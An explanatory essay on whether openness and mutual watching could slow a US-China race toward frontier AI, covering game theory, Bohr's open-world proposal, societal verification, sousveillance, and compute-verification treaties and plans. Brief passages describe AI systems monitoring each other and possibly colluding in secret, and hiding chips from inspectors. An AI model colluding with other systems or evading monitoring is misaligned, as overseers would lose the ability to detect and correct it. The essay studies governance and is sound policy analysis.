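# Can transparency and mutual accountability slow an AI arms race between states?

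## What is an AI arms race, and what part does secrecy play in it?

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up a capability mainly in response to each other. The threat a government responds to may be real, or it may exist only in its own estimates. Britain and Germany competed in this way over battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles during the Cold War. An AI arms race would be over frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Most writers have the United States and China in mind.

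Much of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. Some strategists believe that the first country to develop either could dominate all the others. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in such a race: a country could race and still lose, the competition could set off a war, and humans could lose control of the systems they had built. Earlier arms races already carried the risks of defeat and war. Loss of control is new, and haste makes it more likely because a developer who thinks a rival is close behind has a reason to spend less time testing a system and repairing its faults.

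An AI arms race can start even if no government wants domination. Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the US government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The commissioners may well have seen this as a precaution, but Chinese officials would have had trouble telling whether it was a precaution or a bid for supremacy, since both would use the same models and data centres.

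A government that cannot tell whether its rival is racing will usually, and reasonably, plan for the worse possibility. Preparing for a race that isn't happening wastes money and perhaps some safety, but failing to prepare for a real one may leave the government at its rival's mercy. The rival's assurances don't help much, because a rival racing in secret would offer the same ones, and a sincere rival could change its mind next year. AI makes the problem worse because, unlike planes or missiles, it "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and current assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. They expect different governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A government that overestimates its rival then builds to match that estimate, and the rival sees the build-up and raises its own estimate.

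### Two games

So secrecy can fuel a race by creating fear, but openness wouldn't necessarily stop one. That depends on what each state would choose if it could see everything its rival did. Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, illustrate the different possibilities. In both, two states decide at the same time whether to slow down or race. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's number first.

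In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would like best to race while the other slows:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. Even if A could see everything in B's laboratories, it would still race, whatever it saw. To get a different result, someone would have to change the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing, or the two states would have to face the same choice repeatedly, so that racing now would lead the other to stop holding back later.

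In an assurance game (some writers on AI prefer "trust dilemma"), racing alone is worth less than slowing together. That could be the case if a state that won the race might still lose control of what it had built:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by copying B. There are two equilibria, one in which both slow and one in which both race, and each state's choice turns on what it expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will slow, and treat the numbers as amounts and not only as ranks. On average slowing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better once *p* exceeds one half. (In the prisoner's dilemma the same calculation puts racing exactly one point ahead at every value of *p*.)

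Now suppose that being left behind would be a catastrophe for A, worth −5 instead of 1. The threshold rises to seven eighths, so A will race unless it is almost 90% sure that B will show restraint, even though A still likes mutual restraint best. Evidence that moves *p* across the threshold can change A's decision in either direction. For example, an inspection that found a hidden project would push A into racing too.

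Writers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is the more familiar comparison, and journalists have applied it to AI companies, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier authors who hold that states face a trust dilemma instead. In the paper's own model, the outcome depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If they don't think it would be bad enough, racing is the only stable outcome between evenly matched states. If they do, a mutual pause is also stable, provided that each side trusts the other to keep to it. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar shift for two competing firms in *Racing to Ruin*. These models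 can't show which case applies to Washington and Beijing, because that depends on how bad each government believes a loss of control would be, and their beliefs may differ.

### What openness can consist of

Proposals for openness differ in what they would have states reveal. A state could reveal its capability, meaning what its best AI systems can do. It could reveal its compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models, which gives a rough idea of capability and leaves larger physical traces. It could also reveal its safety practice, meaning the tests a developer runs, the faults it finds and its readiness to hold a system back. Seeing good safety practice might reassure a rival without teaching it how to build anything, whereas a rival could immediately use research content, meaning the methods themselves. Intentions are probably the hardest to show, because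 outsiders can't measure them and have to infer them from conduct.

The effect of transparency also depends on who receives the information. A rival government admitted to a laboratory would learn whether it should worry, along with anything it could copy. An inspectorate could report its conclusions and keep the details confidential. Published information reaches citizens and journalists, but also foreign intelligence services. The effect also depends on whether any of these observers can act on what they find, through a court, a sanction, a vote or a matching change in policy.

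Transparency means that others can learn what an actor is doing, whether or not the actor chose to tell them, so satellites, leaks and spies all add to it. Accountability means that those who learn of misconduct can penalize it. Verification is narrower than transparency and means checking whether a party keeps a commitment it has stated. A spy who copies a rival's test results makes the rival more transparent but verifies nothing if the rival never promised anything. Even when inspectors prove that a state has broken a treaty, the state may go unpunished. Only penalties would help in the one-off prisoner's dilemma, while reliable verification might be enough by itself in the assurance game.

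In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that every frontier developer admit "embedded evaluators" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). These outside specialists would have access like an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Something like an inspectorate would then verify safety practice, but whether this makes a company accountable depends on what the recipients of a bad report can do to it. The Chinese government would not directly learn anything from this arrangement, and Amodei treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a separate step, where verifying compliance has its own difficulties.

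### Hidden models and calls for a slower pace

Secrecy matters especially in AI because developers hold models stronger than the ones they have released. Outsiders who judge a company or a country by its public products therefore underestimate its current capabilities. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this gap in a model of two firms and finds that a longer delay before outsiders can see new capabilities makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The time between a rival's hidden move and its discovery is called the detection lag. A lag of the same length may matter more now than it used to. According to Amodei, AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and a model can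 do that work long before its release.

The heads of two leading AI companies have said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did too. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would also pause. At the same forum, Amodei said that he "would prefer that" but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*.

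These remarks are more informative than the common complaint that no company can risk slowing down alone. That complaint fits either game, because slowing alone brings the worst payoff in both tables. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma would want to race if the others paused, and Hassabis and Amodei said the opposite. If they meant it, they have the preferences of an assurance game. Such statements are easy to make without meaning them, however, and both men were speaking as heads of companies, not for governments.

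During 2026 the debate shifted from pausing AI to pacing it, which means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. On 4 June Anthropic backed giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The following week OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate such a slowdown (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). On 28 July employees of several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which cited the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.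 They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. As Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked for tools to use if slowing ever becomes necessary.

The number of people who signed the statement grew within days, so published counts differ. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, Semafor gave 1,224, and Willison (2026) quoted a figure of 1,324 on 2 August. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, calls them "more than 1,300 computer scientists", but the statement's own website correctly calls them "employees of frontier AI companies". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list on the first day, when it had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. They include chief scientists and many researchers,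 but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. These four American companies account for all but 18 of the signatories, so the list is good evidence of opinion inside American laboratories but almost none of opinion inside Chinese ones.

Amodei, who had signed the July statement, published his own essay on 12 September. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hoped for an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed that the pace should be slower, Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* for *The New York Times*. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had opposed the July statement, although the chief scientist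 of Meta's AI division had signed it. Days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said that the United States could not pause because China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His case for pacing differs from the joint pause he preferred in January, but both positions reflect distrust of rivals.

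### The dispute over the term

Not everyone accepts that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. Those who do can point to President Trump's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and to Chinese investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a one-sided moratorium by citing the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap toward superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. But one company's investment plan is not a state's strategy, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They describe the race as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States.

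In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He then asks what a "lead" in AI consists of: which capabilities it covers, how large it is, how long it lasts, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. If a small lead is worth little, the temptation to race is weaker than the slogans suggest.

An imagined threat can drive an arms race, so the danger could be real even if the sceptics are right about China today. Rendall and colleagues therefore urge Washington to avoid provoking a race. If the United States began a crash programme to beat a Chinese effort that did not exist, Beijing would have a good reason to start one.

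## Where does the idea of mutual watching come from?

The belief that openness restrains the powerful is much older than AI. One influential modern version comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper argued that no ruler or planner can foresee everything a policy will do, so every government makes mistakes, and it matters a great deal how soon someone notices them. He thought science also advances by finding errors, as scientists propose theories and try hard to refute them. In politics, he cared less about who should rule than about how institutions can keep bad rulers from doing too much damage. He valued elections because they let citizens remove a government without bloodshed.

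In Popper's account, criticism has force because a government that ignores it can lose office. That works inside one society, but nobody can vote out a foreign government. The physicist Niels Bohr was already struggling with the harder case of relations between states before Popper's book appeared.

### Bohr's open world

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that Britain and the United States were building an atomic bomb. In a July 1944 memorandum, which he later reprinted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he warned President Roosevelt of a "competition prepared in secrecy" between nations. He thought governments could prevent one only by exchanging information and opening up their industry, including their military preparations.

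Bohr wanted the Western allies to raise the matter before the bomb was ready. He thought the side with the lead should move first, because a later approach might look like coercion. He also expected the talks to let each government judge the others' sincerity by the concessions they offered. Churchill listened with obvious irritation in May 1944. Roosevelt was more encouraging in August, but in September the two leaders rejected the idea and ordered inquiries into Bohr, in case he leaked secrets to the Russians.

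During the war Bohr treated openness as one part of an agreement to control atomic weapons. After negotiations at the United Nations stalled, he put openness first. In 1948 he suggested to the US Secretary of State, George Marshall, that America offer "immediate measures towards openness on a mutual basis". He reasoned that governments could not agree on controls because they distrusted each other, and that this distrust arose partly because closed borders distorted what each knew about the other's motives. He thought the offer would do good even if Moscow refused it, because refusing would make Moscow seem to lack confidence in its own cause. He made the argument public in the open letter of 9 June 1950.

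The weak point is that openness was supposed to give states confidence, but they need some confidence before they will open up. In 1944 Bohr wrote that such concessions "would hardly be conceivable" without a guarantee of common security. By 1948 he was asking for openness without that guarantee.

The letter concedes that openness would also require bigger changes from countries building new social structures "in temporary seclusion", a tactful reference to the Soviet Union. A dictatorship that opens itself to outside inquiry risks losing control of its own people as well as its military secrets. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr understood that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet government, so he had wanted to approach Moscow very early.

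The Korean War began sixteen days after Bohr published the letter. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial photography under the name Open Skies, which was far less than Bohr had asked for. Soviet physicists waited decades for the letter's first publication in Russian, which Suvorov (1985) introduced in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

### Inspection by the people

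If a government refuses inspection, its own citizens might still report what it is hiding. Lewis Bohn, in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, developed this idea independently in the 1950s. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a RAND paper, described the approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

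Melman's argument rests on how much labor a secret weapons program would need. In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) he estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 years of labor. Any government would need thousands of workers in many trades to do that. In an article that Bansak (2012) quotes, Melman wrote that a single leak from anyone preparing a secret stockpile "would be sufficient to frustrate its use".

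A secret becomes harder to keep as more people know it. Suppose that each of *n* people who know a secret has the same small chance *q* of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a thousand, there is a 95% chance that a secret shared by 50 people will be kept, but with 5,000 people the chance falls below 1%. In practice, people's decisions aren't independent. Fear of the police or loyalty to the nation can silence all of them at once, and Melman conceded that a government ruling by terror might manage to silence everyone.

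Under his proposals, a disarmament treaty would make reporting a legal duty, and an international inspectorate would explain to the public what suspicious work looks like. Citizens would write to the inspectorate by ordinary post. Inspectors would keep mailing themselves test letters from all over the country to find out whether the authorities were intercepting mail. Bohn wanted every participating government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the report proved false.

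In 1958, Melman's colleague William Evan arranged a poll in six countries to find out whether people would inform on their own country. Support for a duty to report secret weapons projects ranged from 54% in Britain to 86% in West Germany, and the share who said they would report one themselves ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan. But Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, pointed out that the question asked about "someone" in the respondent's country who was secretly making weapons, so many people may have pictured a criminal gang rather than their own government. The pollsters also had no data from the Soviet Union, where Melman expected little help from the public.

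Portnoy added that besides being willing to report violations, people need a safe channel and must be able to recognize a violation, and whoever receives the reports must be able to tell true ones from false. A worker who machines one part of a missile may not know what it is for, and a few scientists could assemble three or four suitcase bombs on their own. He also worried that a cheating government could flood the system with false reports. He proposed sending reports about one country to its rival, which would check them against its own intelligence before demanding an explanation.

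The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev fully accepted the idea of inspection by the people when a scientist put it to him in 1960, and said he would sign such a proposal "at any time", but nothing came of it. Portnoy found that politicians and scholars had almost completely ignored the idea since then.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, revived the idea of mutual watching after the Cold War under the name "societal verification". He argued that abolishing nuclear weapons requires better verification than reducing them. In *Societal Verification* (1993) he wrote that detection methods that work 90 to 95% of the time are generally good enough for other weapons, but in a world without nuclear weapons, a state that hid even a few could blackmail everyone else. He thought technical inspection would never be reliable enough to rule this out, so citizens would have to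 help with verification.

Rotblat also proposed that scientists monitor their own professions. A register of specialists would show who had changed jobs or suddenly stopped publishing, either of which might mean that a secret project had recruited them. Rotblat knew that informing on colleagues feels like treachery, but he hoped that people would develop a loyalty to mankind that outranked loyalty to the nation, much as loyalty to the nation outranks loyalty to smaller groups.

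Governments have not accepted this either. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023), in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, recount that campaigners proposed a "Rotblat clause" for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the negotiators did not agree to it. The three authors are sympathetic to Rotblat but warn that most of the private groups that now study nuclear sites from satellite pictures work in the United States and Western Europe, and tend to look at countries that Western governments already suspect. Such lopsided watching may feed a security dilemma.

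### Brin's argument for looking back

Bohr and Rotblat began with weapons. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, began with cheap cameras. In *The Transparent Society* (1998) he argued for "reciprocal transparency", the principle that whoever watches must be open to being watched. From the book and his later defence of it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Surveillance technology will keep getting smaller, cheaper and better, and powerful people will have it whatever the law says. No society has ever managed to blind its elites.
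2. Rules against looking don't protect the weak, because elites write the rules and exploit the exceptions.
3. Since the weak can't stop the strong from seeing them, their best protection is the power to see the strong.
4. People who know that others can catch them, and make them answer for it, commit fewer abuses.
5. So a free society should give everyone the power to look, instead of trying to hide everyone from view.

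Brin doesn't think this would abolish privacy. His favorite example is a restaurant, where diners could easily eavesdrop on the next table but mostly don't, because the people there would notice. If paper screens separated the tables, someone could listen through the paper without being noticed.

The argument depends most on its third and fourth steps, which don't always hold. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, points out that some corruption continues even when it is fully public. Politicians can openly accept campaign money and then protect sugar producers from imports, because each voter loses too little to change their vote over it. Brin himself devotes part of his book to conditions under which transparency doesn't produce accountability and secrecy may be the only hope for "the little guy".

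### Schneier's objection

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, made the more basic objection that being equally visible does not make people equally powerful. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, open a record on you or add you to a watch list, while you learn only a name from seeing the officer's card.

Schneier compared a person's existing power to an exponent that sets how much new information is worth to them. In an invented example, two people each learn 2 units of information. The one with power 1 gains 2¹, or 2, while the one with power 3 gains 2³, or 8, so the gap between them grows even though both learned the same amount. Schneier concluded that forcing openness on governments is generally good, because it narrows the gap, and that forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad.

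In *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin replied that powerful people also gain more from secrecy, so a secretive society favors them even more than a transparent one. His remedy is to reduce their advantage. Citizens can pool their power in campaign groups, and free societies can set elites against one another, such as regulators against tycoons and unions against managers. He also argued against requiring transparency only from the powerful, because whoever decides who counts as powerful will probably belong to an elite.

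Schneier and Brin were closer than they sounded. Schneier praised Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old murder suspect who had secretly recorded his police interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. Brin could also cite the case, since a weaker party had protected himself by recording a stronger one. But the recording helped Crespo because a court would listen to it. Brin's whole reply depends on such institutions, and Schneier's objection is hard to answer where they are missing.

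### Sousveillance

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who builds wearable computers, coined the word "sousveillance" from the French for "below" and "to watch". In *Sousveillance* (2003), he and his Toronto colleagues Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman described it as giving individuals the tools to observe those in authority. Their best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. The tape led to a state trial of four officers, and the jury did not convict them, but a federal jury convicted two of the four at a second trial in 1993.

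Mann and his students tried sousveillance in the streets, shops and malls of a Canadian city in 2001. Passers-by usually accepted being filmed by ordinary people. Shop staff objected, especially in places like casinos and jewelry stores, which had the most surveillance cameras of their own. Staff were more tolerant of people who said that their employer required them to wear the camera or that they couldn't take it off. When asked who was responsible for a shop's own cameras, clerks pointed to managers, managers to head office and head office to the insurers. Mann and colleagues staged these encounters as performances, not controlled experiments, so they illustrate how officials can react but are weaker evidence of how common those reactions are.

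Brin and Mann both want citizens to film the police, but their aims differ. Brin describes a society in which everybody can see everybody, and he accepts that the strong will keep watching the weak. In Mann's sousveillance, people with less power watch those with more, and much of its purpose is to make people notice and question a one-sided arrangement. He might even see a world in which everyone records everyone as a defeat, since he and his co-authors warn that universal watching may in the end "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure". In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)* (2016), Mann again complained that fixed surveillance cameras often capture only part of the truth.

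### From citizens to states

Brin's first premise applies quite well to rival states. Governments already spy on one another, and none can reliably stop the others. The fourth premise is harder to apply, because a state caught misbehaving has no equivalent of Crespo's court to fear.

Suppose that American intelligence discovers a secret Chinese AI project, or the other way round. The UN Security Council could impose sanctions, but either country could veto them. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Foreign newspapers can report the discovery, but their readers can't vote in the country running the project. The government that made the discovery would have to respond on its own, and its most obvious response would be to speed up its own work, whereas a diner who catches someone snooping doesn't usually start snooping in return.

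Schneier's objection is weaker between great powers. The United States and China are much closer to equals than a citizen and a police officer are, and each can hurt the other through trade or by matching what it does. The objection applies fully to smaller countries, which might open their laboratories to a superpower but be unable to act on what they learned in return.

Bohr's argument requires less than Brin's, which relies on deterrence and so needs someone who can penalize misconduct. Bohr relied mainly on reassurance. Governments that saw there was no secret build-up would lose one reason to start their own. Reassurance can work without punishment in an assurance game, but Bohr's openness would fail in a prisoner's dilemma. Bohr assumed that common security was in every nation's deepest interest. He may have been right, but he couldn't know whether Stalin agreed.

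Inspection by the people needs both mechanisms, with citizens supplying the information and a treaty supplying the penalties. Rotblat therefore assumed an international authority strong enough to enforce the treaty and a political climate in which states were willing to sign it. His scheme could help sustain an agreement, but it doesn't explain how mistrustful rivals would reach one.

A government's own citizens can also hold it accountable. A disclosure about an American project could lead to hearings in Congress or lose a president votes. A similar disclosure about a Chinese project would put much less pressure on Beijing. Openness of this kind might therefore restrain only one rival, which gives the more open country a reason to refuse it.

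### Applying the idea to AI

Bohr, Melman and Rotblat wrote about states and nuclear weapons. The University of Copenhagen's *Open World Conference 2025* (2025), which marked the 75th anniversary of Bohr's letter, included AI among its topics. But the writers who first applied mutual watching to AI were mostly thinking of programmers, companies or the AI systems themselves.

Brin made his fullest proposal in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, published in *Wired* in 2023. He expected advanced AI systems to become too quick and complicated for people to supervise unaided, so he suggested that the systems supervise one another, much as a person facing a clever lawyer hires another clever lawyer. Each AI would need a lasting identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, so that others could trace its actions and refuse to deal with it if it misbehaved. Systems that exposed wrongdoing by their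 rivals would earn rewards.

Under this proposal, AI systems would hold each other accountable as competing elites do. They could also collude, a problem Brin recognized in human elites, who "keep rediscovering tricks of secret collusion". The proposal also deals with rivalry between machines rather than between states. A registry can shut an unregistered AI out of commerce, but it has little power over a system that a government runs in a military laboratory. Brin did consider relations between states in *The Transparent Society*, where a chapter on global transparency suggests that openness could make "the difference between peace and war".

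The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued for openness in AI in *Open Source AI* (2008). He wrote that people who design and manage AI act as agents for all of humanity, whether or not the law recognizes it. Because the stakes are so high, he expected an intense temptation to corruption and argued that the public must be able to inspect their designs. Outside readers might also catch errors the designers had missed, which is close to Popper's point about criticism. Hibbard would have relied on law and public opinion to bring about this openness, but these forces act within a country and wouldn't oblige a foreign government to publish anything.

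In a 2009 blog post, *Happy Goldfish Bowl to You, to Me, to Everyone*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered how sousveillance would affect individuals. If everyone's oddities became public, people might feel pressure to conform, or they might become more tolerant. He also imagined "strong sousveillance", in which people could see into one another's minds, but he doubted that seeing a mind would be the same as understanding it. That doubt applies to AI too, since an inspector with full access to a system may still not know what it will do. He and Joel Pitt later argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that developers could make friendly AGI more likely even if nobody could guarantee it. One of their suggestions, which anticipates Brin, is to build a community of AGIs with similar ethics so that the others can correct any member that goes wrong.

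In the same year, Goertzel explored almost the reverse of sousveillance. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) considers building a mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers to hold back the development of anything much more intelligent. It would constrain states by watching everyone from above. But rival governments would first have to agree on who should build it and trust the builder, and they would be no closer to the confidence that Bohr wanted openness to create.

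## What kinds of openness have been proposed for AI?

Proposals for openness about AI range from setting up a telephone line between two defence ministries to publishing almost all frontier research. The more demanding proposals would let a rival learn more, and most of them would also limit what anyone may build.

### Confidence-building measures

The mildest proposals are confidence-building measures, steps such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise that lower the chance of misreading a rival. Governments can adopt them without a treaty and drop them just as easily. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, discusses several for military AI. It describes talk of an AI arms race as overblown and warns instead of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces put poorly tested systems into service because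 they expect their rivals to do so first.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) suggested that armed forces publish how they test AI systems, without revealing what the systems can do. A general who knew that the other side tested carefully would have less reason to cut his own tests short. CNAS acknowledged that this openness could also help a rival test better and so field more reliable weapons. Another suggestion is an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near another country's forces, perhaps with a hotline for incidents. Outsiders can't read a drone's code, but they could check compliance by watching how it behaves.

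A workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, extended the idea to the general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the measures the participants favored, including hotlines, shared reports of accidents and near misses, joint exercises to find a model's weaknesses, and system cards, in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks. The participants knew that states dislike revealing their capabilities. But research on making models safe is largely separate from research on making them more powerful, so a developer can publish its safety tests and keep its other methods secret.

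These measures might calm a rival who fears careless testing, but they disclose too little to show whether a state is racing. A company usually publishes a system card when it releases a model, so the card doesn't cover stronger models that the company is still using in private. Hotlines also depend on someone answering. Shoker and colleagues recount that the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. Some researchers thought Chinese officers saw transparency as a disadvantage, and another thought nobody wanted the blame for passing on the message.

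### Declared compute and monitored training

States could declare their compute by telling others how many AI chips they have and where the chips are. Rivals could then see whether a build-up was under way without learning how to build the models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends "trusted, visible, and confidential" ways of checking claims about frontier AI, partly to prevent an arms race. Confidentiality matters because a government is more likely to admit inspectors who keep its secrets.

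Companies could start being more open without any agreement between governments. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges employees of frontier companies to press their employers to publish training compute, data and model architecture again, as they once did. The paper says this is unlikely to shift the balance between the United States and China, because the leading companies in both countries probably know most of this information already. If so, publication would inform citizens and independent researchers but do little to reassure the Chinese government.

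Governments can also monitor each other's compute without permission. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of doing this. It also recommends building a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify, to show sceptical governments what inspection involves.

Monitored training goes further than a declaration, since inspectors or devices would check what the chips are doing. They would need to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, which is called inference. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives examples of rules that governments could enforce this way. One would forbid developers to use a new system, even internally, until it was on an approved list. This would address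 hidden models, because a company could no longer secretly use an unreleased model to help develop its successor.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that would stop the race altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit training by the number of basic arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses:

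- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone could train freely.

The upper limit is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was already public, had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Owners would have to keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore trace existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and informers.

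The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable. The reason for the ban is that limits on compute can't last unless algorithms also stop improving. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring it.

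To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and spy on one another. The authors think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Rotblat had the same hope for his register of nuclear specialists. Inspectors would also examine the training that the treaty allowed, where an unfamiliar method would show that someone had been doing forbidden research.

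The treaty would require less disclosure than some milder-sounding plans, since neither government would have to show the other its algorithms, but it would require much more restraint. It would weaken the motive to rush, because a state confident that nobody else was building superintelligence would have no need to build it first. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades. They admit that it would give up useful AI and America's lead, might leak secrets to inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist, so they suggest beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures.

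### Plan A

The most detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would let AI development continue, but in full view. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. It tells a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". The group puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from the same summer.

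The blogger Scott Alexander contributed some of the writing and explained the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so both countries can send auditors and allow sales only to licensed customers.
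2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres so large that they are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, at the same speed, in both countries.
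5. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts. They then use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make anything more powerful safe.

One forecast is that the search would find at least 98.5% of a rival's chips, but nobody has tried it. The deal has to work even if the rival uses the remaining 1.5% for a secret project. That depends on the response window, the time left to act after a breach before it gives the rival a decisive advantage. Alexander reports that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to reach that point.

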